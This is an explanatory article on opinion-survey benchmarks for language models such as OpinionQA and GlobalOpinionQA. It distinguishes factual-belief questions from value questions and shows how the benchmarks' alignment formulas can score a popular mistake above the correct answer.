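# Factual-belief questions and value questions in opinion-survey benchmarks for language models

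## How opinion surveys became tests of language models

An opinion-survey benchmark compares a language model's answers to poll questions with the answers people gave. A language model is a program that, given some text, assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text; chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Most benchmarks for language models resemble school exams, with an answer key and a score equal to the share of questions the model gets right. Opinion-survey benchmarks replace the key with the answers of a population, such as American adults or adults in Turkey, and a model scores well when its answers are spread over the options in the same proportions as that population's.

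Much of this work draws on two sets of questions from 2023. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, March 2023) introduced OpinionQA, which uses polls of Americans. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, June 2023) introduced GlobalOpinionQA, which covers many countries. Chatbots were by then giving opinions when users asked for them. DeepMind's dialogue model Sparrow, for example, had answered that the death penalty should not exist. The people who wrote the training text, the paid workers who rated the model's replies and the developers may all have influenced such an answer, and Santurkar and colleagues wanted to know whose opinions the models reflected. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues worried that a model that mostly gives the views of a few populations could make everyone's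 views more alike.

### From a poll to a test

Polls suited the purpose because pollsters had already done the difficult work of recruiting respondents and testing questions. The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American organisation, runs the American Trends Panel, a standing group of about 10,000 people whom it recruits by writing to randomly chosen household addresses. Pew's staff pick the topics, test wordings in focus groups and often run an open-ended pilot to learn which answer options people need. Respondents also report their age, party, religion and other characteristics. Pew gives each respondent a weight, a number that corrects for some kinds of people being harder to reach.

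One of Pew's questions asks whether organic fruits and vegetables are generally better for one's health than conventionally grown foods, worse, or neither. To turn this into a test of a model, the researcher sends it the question as text, with the letters A, B and C before the three options and D before "Refused", and stops where the answer letter should come next. Suppose the model puts a probability of 0.40 on A, 0.10 on B, 0.30 on C and 0.05 on D, with the remaining 0.15 on other text. Santurkar and colleagues set the refusal aside and rescale the probabilities of A, B and C to sum to one, which gives 50%, 12.5% and 37.5%. These shares are the model's *answer distribution* for the question. They compare refusal rates separately, and the rate here is 0.05 out of 0.85, or about 6%.

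On the human side, the answer distribution of a group $H$ on question $q$ is

$$D_H(q) = \sum_{h \in H} w_h F(h,q)$$

where $F(h,q)$ marks the option that respondent $h$ chose and the weights $w_h$ sum to one. If everyone counts equally, this is just the percentage of the group that picked each option. With survey weights, a respondent from an under-sampled part of the population counts for more. $H$ can be the whole sample or a part of it, such as Democrats or people over 65.

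The researcher then measures how similar the two distributions are on each question and averages over all questions. This average is the *alignment score*, which in OpinionQA runs from 0 to 1, with 1 for a perfect match. "Alignment" here means only that a model's answers resemble a group's, so a high score is not evidence that the model is safe or behaves well.

A *default answer* is what the model gives when the prompt names no group. A *steered answer* is what it gives when the prompt tells it to speak as a member of some group or to predict how a member would answer. Santurkar and colleagues steered models by placing one of three things before the question: an earlier survey answer (about party affiliation, for example), a short free-text biography, or an instruction to pretend to be, for example, a Democrat. Durmus and colleagues asked the model how someone from a named country would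 answer. They also asked questions in Russian, Chinese and Turkish, without naming a country, to see whether the language alone would shift the answers.

Researchers can read a model's answer from the probabilities it assigns to the answer letters, or they can ask it to write out percentages for a group. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, compared the two methods on World Values Survey questions by prompting three models to predict a specific group's opinion. On average, the methods gave different top options on 37% of the questions. A model's written percentages can therefore match a group's closely even when its most likely reply is not the group's most common answer, so its alignment score depends on how it is asked. In *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026), the model instead gives free-text interview answers, which a second model sorts into the survey's categories. Ma, Wang and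 colleagues (2024) reviewed the field in *The Potential and Challenges of Evaluating Attitudes, Opinions, and Values* and warned that differences in prompting and in reading answers from the output had already produced inconsistent findings.

### The two collections

OpinionQA contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 American Trends Panel surveys, which Pew conducted between 2017 and 2021. Each survey had a theme, such as guns, trust in science, misinformation, race, privacy or economic inequality, and between 2,524 and 10,221 respondents. Santurkar and colleagues computed answer distributions for the whole sample and for 60 demographic groups defined by traits such as region, age, education, income, religion, party and ideology.

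They changed Pew's wording as little as they could. They rewrote questions that referred back to earlier ones so that each stood alone, and dropped questions whose phrasing depended on the respondent's previous answer. They also split lists into separate questions, so a single Pew item on what affects happiness became one question about money, another about exercise, and so on. The collection therefore contains groups of near-identical questions. Because every question counts equally in the average, a large group affects the score more than a single question does.

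GlobalOpinionQA is larger, with 2,556 questions. Of these, 2,203 come from Pew's multinational Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, an international project in which each national team interviews a representative sample of at least 1,200 adults. Durmus and colleagues used a language model to sort the questions by topic, and most fell under "Politics and policy" or "Regions and countries". The reference groups are whole countries. The formula for a country's distribution divides the number of respondents who chose an option by the number who answered the question, and it includes no survey weights.

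When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important, 41.2% of Americans and 83.08% of Russians chose the economy. The model that Durmus and colleagues tested gave that answer a probability of 1.35%. Averaging a country's answers hides disagreement among its citizens, a simplification that Durmus and colleagues acknowledge they had to make.

The collections also differ in how they handle non-answers. OpinionQA excludes the refusal option when comparing models' answers with people's, while many GlobalOpinionQA questions include "Don't know" as an option, sometimes combined with refusal. Someone who doesn't know the answer to a factual question hasn't made a mistake about it, so "Don't know" replies must be counted separately from mistakes.

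### Four kinds of survey question

Santurkar and colleagues distinguish their questions from factual ones, writing that "there is no 'correct' answer in our setting." They contrast their material, which they call inherently subjective, with research on truthfulness, where the right behaviour is fairly well defined. In later work, Liu and colleagues (2026) write that no single answer to an opinion-survey question is correct, and *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) describes the World Values Survey's questions as highly subjective and value-oriented. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) includes perceptions of science and public health among its "subjective topics".

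The description fits many questions. For example, GlobalOpinionQA includes one on whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. This is a *value item*, a question about what is good, right, important or preferred, with no answer that evidence alone could show to be correct.

The organic vegetables question, by contrast, is a *belief item*, a question about how the world is. Organic produce either is or is not generally better for health than conventional produce, and finding out requires nutrition research, even if that research is unsettled. An answer can be correct or mistaken even when the truth is hard to establish, and the question remains one of fact rather than value even though people disagree about it.

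Some questions are *mixed items*, whose answers depend on both a factual belief and a value. For example, OpinionQA includes a question about how much of a problem made-up news is for keeping the public informed, with options from "A very big problem" to "Not a problem at all". The answer depends on the respondent's factual beliefs about how much made-up news there is and how it affects people's knowledge, and on how bad they consider that harm. Two people who agree on the facts could answer differently without either being wrong.

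A *self-report item* is about the respondent's own life or experience. For example, Pew asked gun owners how many of the guns in their home they keep loaded. Each household has its own true answer, but a language model has no home or guns. When a model puts 60% on "None are kept loaded", the number can serve as an estimate about gun owners, but not as a true report about the model.

A single average over all four kinds of item hides a conflict between matching a population and answering correctly. A gap between a model and a population on a value item is a difference of opinion, but when a large part of the population gets a belief item wrong, a model can match the population perfectly only by giving the wrong answer just as often. A model that always answers correctly therefore loses points. How much this matters depends on how many of the questions have correct answers, whether respondents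 believe what they tell the pollster, and what the score is used for.

### What the scores are for

Santurkar and colleagues call OpinionQA a probe, a tool for seeing what a model does, and ask developers not to optimise for it indiscriminately as a benchmark. They note that a model that represented human opinion perfectly might also replicate human biases that one would not want it to match, such as racist views. A model's default answers also cannot match everyone's views. Democrats and Republicans disagree about abortion, for example, so a model cannot fully agree with both. Santurkar and colleagues add that multiple-choice answers may not carry over to the open-ended conversations in which people use these systems.

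Durmus and colleagues warn that survey questions designed for people may work poorly for models. This is a problem of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what its users think it measures. Anthropic's *Dataset Card for GlobalOpinionQA* (2023), which accompanies the public data, includes the same warning. Durmus and colleagues' stated aim is to measure whether models under-represent or over-represent certain perspectives, and they do not prescribe how models should reflect human values.

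Both collections were built to *audit* a model's default answers, that is, to find out which populations the model resembles when nobody has told it whom to imitate. The findings are descriptive. A large gap between a model's answers and those of older Americans, for example, is worth a developer's attention but doesn't by itself show that the model is at fault.

Other researchers use the score to grade predictions. The model stands in for respondents, for example to let a pollster try out a questionnaire before paying for interviews. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets, including OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, to test how well models predict the answers of groups. Some of the other datasets consist of factual problems, for which the model has to predict the answers people *think* are correct. If a third of a group picks a wrong answer, the model should predict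 that a third will pick it. Hu and colleagues separate these problem-solving questions from "self-assessment" questions, in which respondents choose the description that fits them best, and cite OpinionQA as a dataset that contains some. That label suits the question about loaded guns much better than the one about organic vegetables, which is a reason to classify questions individually rather than by dataset.

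Models can also be trained to reproduce survey answers. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions* (2025) introduces SubPOP, a collection of poll results 6.5 times the size of earlier ones, and reports that fine-tuning on it brings a model's answers closer to those of the groups it is asked to imitate, including on OpinionQA. The purpose is still prediction, but training changes the model itself. It is an open question whether a model that has learned to match a group when told to will also drift towards that group's answers when a user simply wants to know something.

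Bhattacharyya, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHA*, come closer to treating a match with the public's answers as a goal in itself. They trained models on 50 million examples derived from online advertisements and from data on which audiences the advertisements reached, then evaluated them on survey benchmarks, including a version of OpinionQA extended to 14,554 questions from 119 Pew surveys. On the original OpinionQA, their largest model scored 89.95 out of 100 for the match between its default answers and the American public's, against 88.83 for a comparable model without the advertising data. They present such gains as better alignment with society's values, a stronger claim than Santurkar and colleagues had made for the same measure. The rise of about one point, averaged over 1,498 questions, could come from value items or from belief items on which the new model has moved towards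 a popular mistake, and the average alone does not show which.

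## Which survey questions have a correct answer

The World Values Survey instructs its interviewers to tell respondents that "there are no right or wrong answers to any question". But its 2017–2021 questionnaire includes three quiz questions, between those about confidence in institutions and those about club membership. Interviewers introduce them by saying, "Many people don't know the answers to these questions".

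### Facts on record

One question asks which of France, China and India does not have a permanent seat on the United Nations Security Council (India). Another asks whether the International Monetary Fund has its headquarters in Washington, London or Geneva (Washington). A third asks whether Amnesty International deals with climate change, human rights or the destruction of historic monuments (human rights). Readers can check these answers in the UN Charter or the organisations' own documents, so the questions are the clearest kind of belief item.

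Many people get the IMF question wrong. In the World Values Survey (2023) data for Canada, 586 of 4,018 respondents chose Washington, the correct answer, and 1,496 chose Geneva. Survey respondents in Taiwan and Iraq also named Geneva more often than any other city. In the World Values Survey (2024) data for Singapore, seven more people chose Geneva than Washington. Respondents in Chile named Washington more often than either other city, but more than half said they didn't know.

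| Respondents in | Washington (correct) | London | Geneva | Don't know | Wrong, among those who named a city |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, 2020 | 14.6% | 5.6% | 37.2% | 42.6% | 74.6% |
| Chile, 2018 | 21.7% | 14.9% | 9.7% | 51.3% | 53.1% |
| Iraq, 2018 | 20.3% | 13.7% | 36.7% | 25.8% | 71.2% |
| Singapore, 2019–20 | 30.9% | 11.8% | 31.3% | 25.4% | 58.2% |
| Taiwan, 2019 | 15.9% | 7.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% | 73.9% |

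These counts are unweighted, so they describe the people interviewed and only roughly the adult population. The last column is calculated from them. Someone guessing at random among the three cities would be wrong about 67% of the time, so the Canadians, Iraqis and Taiwanese who named a city did worse than chance. Perhaps they associated Geneva with international bodies, since many have offices there. People's errors were not spread evenly over the wrong options.

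The *group error rate* is the share of a group's answers to a belief item that are incorrect, and it depends heavily on whether people who said they didn't know are counted. Including them gives error rates of 42.8% for the Canadians and 43.0% for the Singaporeans, while excluding them gives 74.6% and 58.2%. Both calculations are legitimate. The first measures how common a mistake is in the group, and the second measures how reliable the group's members are when they give an answer.

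Questions about historical events can have equally definite answers. Pew has asked Muslims in several countries whether groups of Arabs carried out the attacks of September 11, 2001. The correct answer is yes, because investigators identified all 19 hijackers, who came from Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Egypt and Lebanon. According to a table in Discover, 56% of Muslims in Britain did not believe that Arabs carried out the attacks, compared with 46% in France, 44% in Germany, 35% in Spain and 28% in the United States. The share who didn't know or refused to answer ranged from 6% in France to 32% in Spain and the United States.

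The American figures also show that a low share of correct answers does not necessarily mean a high share of wrong ones. Among Muslims in the United States, 55% of college graduates answered correctly, against 34% of those with a high-school education or less. Most of that difference came from people who gave no answer (22% of graduates and 36% of the less educated group). The shares who answered incorrectly were closer, at 24% and 30%.

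Gallup put a similar statement to people in predominantly Islamic countries. Very large majorities in Kuwait, Pakistan and Indonesia rejected it, as did most Iranians and Lebanese. Turkey was the only country where more people accepted it than rejected it. Some respondents may have heard the wording as an accusation against Arabs in general. Whether or not respondents believed their answers, the record leaves little doubt that rejecting the statement was wrong.

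### Conditions in "our country"

Most belief questions in opinion surveys have less clear-cut answers than quiz questions. GlobalOpinionQA includes a question about whether the gap between rich and poor people has become better or worse "over the last five years in our country". Among respondents, 91% of Germans, 71% of Americans and 58% of Japanese chose "Worse". Economists can compare these answers with household income surveys and tax records. The result may depend on whether they measure income or wealth, but statistics can still often settle the question.

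To check an answer to this question, one needs to know which country and which five years it refers to. The public release of the collection, Anthropic's *llm_global_opinions*, lists each question's wording, answer options, percentages by country and survey series, but not the year. When a model receives the question on its own, "our country" also doesn't refer to any particular country, so the model's default answer is neither correct nor mistaken. A steered answer is easier to judge, because the prompt supplies the country, but the five years are still missing.

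A few entries lack even more. One asks to what extent the United States takes into account "the interests of", followed by a dash where the name of the respondent's country should be. Another asks whether "this change in the working conditions for ordinary workers" happened because the world has become more connected. The entry leaves out the earlier question that asked about the change, so a reader can't tell whether conditions had improved or worsened.

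Some conditions are hard to observe because people hide them. The World Values Survey asks how often votes are counted fairly in the country's elections, and how many state authorities, business executives and journalists are involved in corruption, with options from "None of them" to "All of them". Audits, prosecutions and confidential surveys of people who have paid bribes provide partial evidence of corruption. In many countries that evidence would be enough to reject "None of them" and probably "All of them", but not to establish whether "Few of them" or "Most of them" is right. A belief item can therefore have clearly wrong answers even when nobody knows which answer is correct.

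Ambiguous wording is another problem, because the correct answer can depend on how a question is read. Pew asked people in 14 countries whether the statement that the United Nations "promotes economic development" applies to the organisation. In GlobalOpinionQA's figures, 54% of South Koreans, 41% of Italians and 32% of Americans said it doesn't. The UN runs a development programme, so if "promotes" means "works for", these people were mistaken. If it means "succeeds in bringing about", the answer depends on evidence about the programme's effects, and a sceptical respondent may have a reasonable argument. Anyone who writes an answer key for such a question has to choose one reading, and respondents may have chosen the other.

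### Causes and effects

The World Values Survey follows a general question about immigration with eight statements about its effects, including "Fills important jobs vacancies", "Increases the crime rate" and "Increases unemployment". These are belief items, which social scientists can study by comparing similar places that received more and fewer immigrants, or the same place before and after many arrived. Such comparisons are harder to interpret than a list of Security Council members, because immigrants often move to places with plenty of jobs, where the number of jobs may have grown for reasons unrelated to immigration.

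The correct answer may also differ between countries. Pew asked whether immigrants increase the risk of terrorism "in our country", and in GlobalOpinionQA 66% of Hungarians, 60% of Italians and 35% of Canadians chose the statement that they do. The three groups were answering about three different countries, so the gap between them doesn't show that anyone was mistaken. To show that, one would need evidence about each country at the time of the survey. (The released wording also omits the second of the two statements between which respondents had to choose, and a model sees only the labels "First statement" and "Second statement".)

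Questions about the *main* cause of something are harder still. In one GlobalOpinionQA question, respondents chose what was "most responsible for Muslim nations' lack of prosperity" from a list of the policies of the United States and other Western nations, lack of democracy, lack of education, Islamic fundamentalism and government corruption. Western policies were the choice of 42% of Turks but 3% of Americans, 40% of whom chose corruption. Historians and economists can investigate how much each factor contributed, but the factors affect one another. If Western support kept a corrupt government in power, for example, it isn't obvious which to blame. Evidence could make some answers much less plausible than others, but two well-informed people might still rank the causes differently.

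The question about organic produce is simpler because it concerns one comparison. Trials and long-term studies of people's diets are the right evidence for it, and they could support "better", "worse" or "neither". A careful answer would also include a level of confidence, which none of the three options allows.

Causal claims also appear under headings that suggest values. In the section "Social values, attitudes & stereotypes", the World Values Survey asks whether people agree that "When a mother works for pay, the children suffer". It also asks whether men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. The first is largely a claim about what happens to children, which researchers can examine by following families over time, although people may disagree about what counts as suffering. The second is about what men and women are entitled to. Sorting the questionnaire by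 topic would put both under gender roles. Santurkar and colleagues assign OpinionQA's questions to 23 broad and 40 narrow topics, but these don't separate the types of question either, since a topic such as guns can include all of them.

The belief items that are hardest to check are the four questions about whether the respondent believes in God, life after death, hell and heaven. They concern how the world is, so they meet the definition of a belief item. But no existing evidence would settle them for both believers and non-believers, so computing a group error rate for them would make no sense. A question is therefore not useful for testing accuracy just because it has a correct answer in principle.

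### Forecasts

Forecast questions are belief items that have no correct answer yet. GlobalOpinionQA includes one about when, if ever, China will replace the United States as the world's leading superpower, with options for the next 10, 20 or 50 years and for not at all. In the Indian sample, which did not cover the whole country, 36% chose "Next 10 years", compared with 12% of Americans. 52% of Americans expected that China would not replace the United States.

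Some forecasts can be checked once the period they cover has ended. If Pew asked the question about the "leading superpower" before October 2016, its ten-year period is already over. Checking the answers would still require a definition of the term, because a country could have the largest economy without the strongest armed forces. Until the period ends, a researcher can judge only whether a forecast was reasonable given the evidence at the time, and reasonable people may disagree about that.

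Questions about likelihood are harder to settle, even after the event. Pew asked how likely it was that a cyberattack would damage public infrastructure such as power grids in the respondent's country, with options from "Very likely" to "Very unlikely". If an attack later occurs, that does not prove that a person who said "Somewhat unlikely" was wrong, just as rain does not prove that a forecast of a 30% chance of rain was wrong. Researchers can check whether events happen about as often as people's answers imply, but they need many forecasts to do so. Interviewers could also record "Has already happened" if a respondent volunteered it, and that answer is a claim about the past rather than a forecast.

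A question that asks for a conditional forecast may never have a known answer. Pew asked whether Iran, if it were to develop nuclear weapons, would be likely to use them for defensive purposes only. Among those who gave an opinion, 84% of Russians and 28% of Americans said yes. If Iran never develops nuclear weapons, there will be no outcome to check either view against.

### Where facts and values mix

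Surveys often ask how big a problem something is. GlobalOpinionQA, for example, includes a question about "People leaving our country for jobs in other countries". In a Honduran sample, 64% called this a very big problem, compared with 10% of Americans. Part of the difference may be factual, because the two countries can differ in how many people leave and how that affects those who stay. Part may be a difference in values, such as how much weight people give to keeping families together compared with a worker's chance of earning more abroad. Migration statistics would help with only the factual part.

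Questions about unfair treatment raise a similar difficulty. The World Values Survey asks how frequently "Racist behavior" occurs in the respondent's neighbourhood, and the answer depends partly on what the respondent counts as racist. Two neighbours who saw the same events could disagree because one of them counts a joke that the other does not. Evidence could correct either of them about how often such jokes occur, but it would not resolve their disagreement about what counts as racist.

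The immigration questions show how a survey can partly separate factual beliefs from values. The World Values Survey first uses a mixed item, which asks for an overall verdict on immigrants' impact on the country's development, from "Very good" to "Very bad". It then presents the eight statements about effects, and then asks what the government should do, with options from letting anyone come to prohibiting entry. Suppose two people both call the impact quite bad. One agrees that immigration increases unemployment, while the other disagrees but says it leads to social conflict. A researcher with all the answers can see that the same verdict rests on different beliefs, but a benchmark that scores each question separately does not capture this.

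### Self-reports and values

The World Values Survey includes many questions like the loaded-gun question. Respondents report how often in the past 12 months their family went without enough food, whether they were the victim of a crime and how often they attend religious services. A model's answer can again serve only as an estimate for the group. If 12% of a country's adults were victims of crime last year, a prediction of 12% is accurate. A prediction that matches the survey results is therefore also correct, provided that respondents neither forgot nor concealed anything.

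Outside evidence also can't settle questions about feelings. Pew asked people to place themselves on a "ladder of life" whose top represents the best possible life for them. Income records or a doctor's report might make someone's answer surprising, but they couldn't prove it wrong.

The pure value items are at the other end of the range from the IMF question. The World Values Survey asks whether abortion, divorce and the death penalty can be justified, on a scale from 1 ("never") to 10 ("always"). It also asks whether people would choose freedom or equality if they could not have both. In GlobalOpinionQA, 67% of Japanese respondents said that drinking alcohol is morally acceptable, and 95% of Pakistani respondents said that it is unacceptable. Medical research on alcohol could influence either group, but someone who objects on religious grounds may have the medical facts right. Some philosophers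 hold that moral questions have correct answers too, but even if so, measurement alone would not supply them.

Factual beliefs can still affect a value item. A person's view of the death penalty may change if they learn whether it deters murder. Survey designers can reduce this influence by stating the facts in the question. In the World Values Survey, respondents choose between prioritizing the environment "even if it causes slower economic growth and some loss of jobs" and prioritizing growth even if the environment suffers. A respondent who thinks that green policies don't cause job losses has to set that belief aside, so the answer mostly reflects priorities.

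A Pew question from before the Iraq war asked how important a reason for using force it would be "if we learned" that Iraq had helped the September 11 attackers, and 86% of Americans answered "Very important". This is a value question, because people could give that answer whether or not they thought Iraq had helped. If Pew had asked whether Iraq was involved, that would have been a factual-belief question with a correct answer.

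### How many questions are of each kind

Neither Santurkar et al. nor Durmus et al. report how many of their questions have a correct answer. The editing that Santurkar et al. describe changed how questions were phrased but did not remove questions of fact. GlobalOpinionQA includes only some of the questions from its source surveys, so a quiz question in the World Values Survey may not be in the benchmark.

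However, belief questions in the wider sense are easy to find. The table below classifies the first 40 questions in the public GlobalOpinionQA file. It is an illustration, not an estimate for the whole collection, because all 40 come from Pew's surveys and a second reader would probably classify several differently. Ratings of leaders, countries and institutions and support for particular policies count as mixed, because these answers usually depend on beliefs about what the leader did or what the policy would achieve.

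| Type | Questions out of 40 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Belief item | 15 | Whether European-owned factories mostly help or mostly hurt the economy |
| Mixed item | 16 | Approval of President Obama's handling of the world economic crisis |
| Value item | 8 | Whether divorce is morally acceptable |
| Self-report item | 1 | Position on the "ladder of life" |

None of the 15 belief items has a settled correct answer as written. They include the forecast about China, the question with the missing country name and two that refer back to a change described in an earlier question. Another asks whether one associates the word "competitive" with the American people, a claim about Americans that would be very hard to test. Perhaps four could have a fairly firm answer if someone supplied the country and year, such as those on the gap between rich and poor and on whether people can openly criticise the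 state.

The file's first entry merges several Pew questions that began with the same phrase. Its wording is about military force and terrorism, but its answer options also include three other pairs of statements, one of them about coronavirus cases. Germany's percentages are spread over two of the pairs, so they do not show how Germans answered any single question.

An answer key for this kind of benchmark would therefore cover far fewer questions than there are belief items. In this sample, it would cover about 4 of the 40, and each of those 4 would need a separate answer for every country.

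## What the scores reward when a question has a correct answer

OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA use different formulas to compare a model's answers with a group's, but neither formula accounts for whether an answer is correct. This is harmless for value items, but for belief items it has consequences that follow from the formulas alone, whichever model is tested.

### The two formulas

Santurkar and colleagues define OpinionQA's alignment score as

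$$\mathcal{A} = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} \left( 1 - \frac{\mathrm{WD}(D_m(q), D_G(q))}{N_q - 1} \right)$$

$Q$ is the set of questions and $|Q|$ is its size. $D_m(q)$ is the model's answer distribution on question $q$, $D_G(q)$ is the group's, and $N_q$ is the number of answer options, excluding refusal. WD is the *1-Wasserstein distance*, the least total movement of probability needed to turn one distribution into the other. The options are numbered in order from 1, so moving 10% of the probability by two places adds 0.2 to the distance. The distance is greatest, at $N_q - 1$, when one distribution has all its probability on the first option and the other has all of it on the last. Dividing by that maximum keeps each question's score between 0 and 1.

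Santurkar and colleagues chose this distance because most survey options come in an order. If every respondent answers "A great deal", a model that always answers "A fair amount" is closer to them than one that always answers "Not at all". On a four-option scale, the first model scores 0.67 and the second scores 0, whereas many common measures rate them equally. A middle answer listed last, such as "Neither", gets the average of the other positions. In the question about organic produce, "Better" is therefore at 1, "Worse" at 2 and "Neither" at 1.5.

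Durmus and colleagues score a model $m$ against a country $c$ with

$$S_{mc} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{q=1}^{n} \left( 1 - \mathrm{JS}(P_m(q), P_c(q)) \right)$$

where $n$ is the number of questions, $P_m(q)$ is the model's answer distribution and $P_c(q)$ is the country's. JS is the *Jensen-Shannon distance*, a measure of difference that ignores the order of the options. For two distributions $P$ and $R$ it is

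$$\mathrm{JS}(P,R) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \log_2 \frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i R_i \log_2 \frac{R_i}{M_i}}, \qquad M_i = \frac{P_i + R_i}{2}$$

$P_i$ and $R_i$ are the probabilities on option $i$, and $M_i$ is their average. Each sum measures how far one distribution departs from that average, and an option with zero probability adds nothing to its sum. With base-2 logarithms, the distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no option. Natural logarithms would multiply every distance by about 0.83 without changing the order of any comparison. Durmus and colleagues note that their method would also work with other measures of similarity.

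### A model that always answers correctly

Take a belief item whose correct option is number $t$, and a model that puts all its probability there. To turn the group's distribution into the model's, every answer has to move to $t$, so there is only one possible distance:

$$\mathrm{WD} = \sum_i p_i \, |i - t|$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the group that chose option $i$. The distance is the group's average distance from the truth, in steps.

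On a two-option item, a model that always answers correctly is zero steps from respondents who are right and one step from those who are wrong. Its average distance from the group is therefore the group's error rate $e$, and it scores $1 - e$. If 30% of the group is wrong, the model scores 0.70.

A model that is never wrong can raise its score only by making the group's mistake. If it puts probability $m$ on the wrong option, and the group's share on that option is $e$ (here 30%), it scores $1 - |m - e|$. Each percentage point that moves from the correct answer to the wrong one adds 0.01, until the model is wrong 30% of the time and scores 1. After that the score falls, and a model that is wrong 60% of the time gets 0.70, the same as a model that is never wrong. With longer lists of options, and under both formulas, a full score still requires the model to give every error the same share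 that the group gives it, because each distance is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

With more than two options, OpinionQA's score also depends on how far off the mistakes are. An always-correct model loses at least $e/(N-1)$ and at most $e$. The special position for "Neither" matters as well. Suppose nutrition research showed that organic produce is neither better nor worse for health. Everyone who chose "Better" or "Worse" would then be half a step from the truth, and a correct model would lose only half the error rate. (Santurkar and colleagues describe the divisor as the largest possible distance, which is 1 on this scale.)

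The Jensen-Shannon distance takes no account of which mistakes people make. If a share $c$ of the group is correct, an always-correct model scores

$$1 - \sqrt{1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(1+c)\log_2(1+c) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,c\log_2 c}$$

on GlobalOpinionQA's formula, however the remaining answers are spread. The square root makes small error rates expensive. When 10% of a group is wrong on a two-option item, the always-correct model loses 0.10 on OpinionQA's formula and 0.23 on GlobalOpinionQA's. When half the group is wrong, it loses 0.50 and 0.56.

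### Why a popular mistake can beat the truth

Many models give nearly the same answer every time they are asked a question. Santurkar and colleagues found that text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, while people's answers were much more spread out. It therefore matters which single answer scores highest.

OpinionQA's formula scores a single answer highest when it matches the group's median answer, whether or not that answer is true. The median is the answer in the middle when all respondents are lined up in the order of the options. Moving the model's answer one option along the scale brings it a step closer to everyone further along and a step away from everyone else, so the move raises the score as long as more than half the group is further along.

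Suppose a survey asks whether violent crime has fallen a lot, fallen a little, risen a little or risen a lot over twenty years, and reliable records show that it has fallen a lot. In the group, 30% choose "Fallen a lot", 15% "Fallen a little", 20% "Risen a little" and 35% "Risen a lot". The table gives the scores of five possible models.

| Model's answer | OpinionQA formula | GlobalOpinionQA formula |
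|---|---|---|
| Always "Fallen a lot" (correct) | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Always "Fallen a little" | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Always "Risen a little" | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| Always "Risen a lot" | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| 25% on each option | 0.93 | 0.86 |

OpinionQA's formula scores the correct answer lower than any of the three false ones. "Risen a little" is the highest-scoring single answer, although fewer people chose it than the correct answer, because it is at most two steps on the answer scale from any respondent's choice. GlobalOpinionQA's formula instead gives the highest score to this group's most common answer, which is also false.

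The model in the last row has no information about crime, yet it scores best. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) found that this can happen in practice. The researchers put 25 questions from the American Community Survey, the US Census Bureau's yearly demographic survey, to 43 models and read the answers from the probabilities of the answer letters, as Santurkar and colleagues had done. All the models favoured the option labelled A, the smaller ones very strongly. When the researchers averaged over different orders of the options to remove this effect, the models' answers were spread almost evenly across the options, whatever the question. As a result, the models seemed to best represent whichever group's answers were closest to even. The same pattern appeared in opinion surveys from earlier studies.

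People who guess at random on a belief item spread their answers evenly. A model that ignores the question's content can do the same, so it could appear to represent the least informed group. This would not happen where uninformed people share a mistake, as with the many Canadians who placed the IMF in Geneva. The study covered models from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and the answers of those trained to follow instructions varied more from question to question, so the problem may be smaller in recent systems.

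Results are also hard to interpret when a model almost always gives the same answer to a question. Santurkar and colleagues compared text-davinci-003 with a sharpened version of each group's opinion distribution, which puts nearly all the probability on the group's most common answer. The model seemed to converge on the most common views of liberals and moderates, which the researchers interpreted as collapsing the diversity of those groups into one opinion. That is a natural interpretation for a value question. But if most liberals answer a factual-belief question correctly, a model that also answers it correctly would produce the same result.

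### Comparing two groups

Benchmark users often care less about a score's level than about which group gets the higher one. Suppose a share $L$ of a benchmark's questions are two-option belief items, and a model answers all of them correctly. Its score for group $G$ is

$$A_G = L\,(1 - e_G) + (1 - L)\,V_G$$

where $e_G$ is the group's average error rate on the belief items and $V_G$ is the model's average score for that group on all the other questions. If the model is equally close to two groups on those other questions, $V_G$ is the same for both and cancels out:

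$$A_2 - A_1 = L\,(e_1 - e_2)$$

Suppose a quarter of the questions are belief items ($L = 0.25$), and the error rates are 0.40 in the first group and 0.16 in the second. The model then scores $0.25 \times 0.24 = 0.06$ higher for the second group, although it favours neither group on any value question. If $V_G = 0.80$ for both groups, the scores are 0.75 and 0.81. This gap would be large by the standards of published results. Santurkar and colleagues' figures for text-davinci-003 differ by 0.039 between Democrats and Republicans.

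Differences in error rates can also hide a real leaning. If the same model were 0.08 closer to the first group on the other questions, those questions would contribute $0.75 \times 0.08 = 0.06$ in the opposite direction, and the two groups would get equal scores. We can't tell from the total whether a model leans towards neither group or has a leaning that happens to offset the groups' mistakes.

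For belief items with more than two options, the average distance from the truth, divided by $N-1$, replaces the error rate. GlobalOpinionQA's formula also produces a gap, but the gap isn't proportional to the difference in error rates. With the invented numbers above, it would be about 0.05.

### What happens to people who don't know

Real survey answers are more complicated than the invented examples. When the World Values Survey asked which country lacks a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, 379 people in Egypt chose India, the correct answer, 43 chose China, 16 chose France and 761 said they didn't know. In Germany, the counts were 944, 194, 63 and 322, in the same order. The calculations below leave out one Egyptian and five Germans coded "No answer", but including them would change no score by more than 0.002. All the counts are unweighted.

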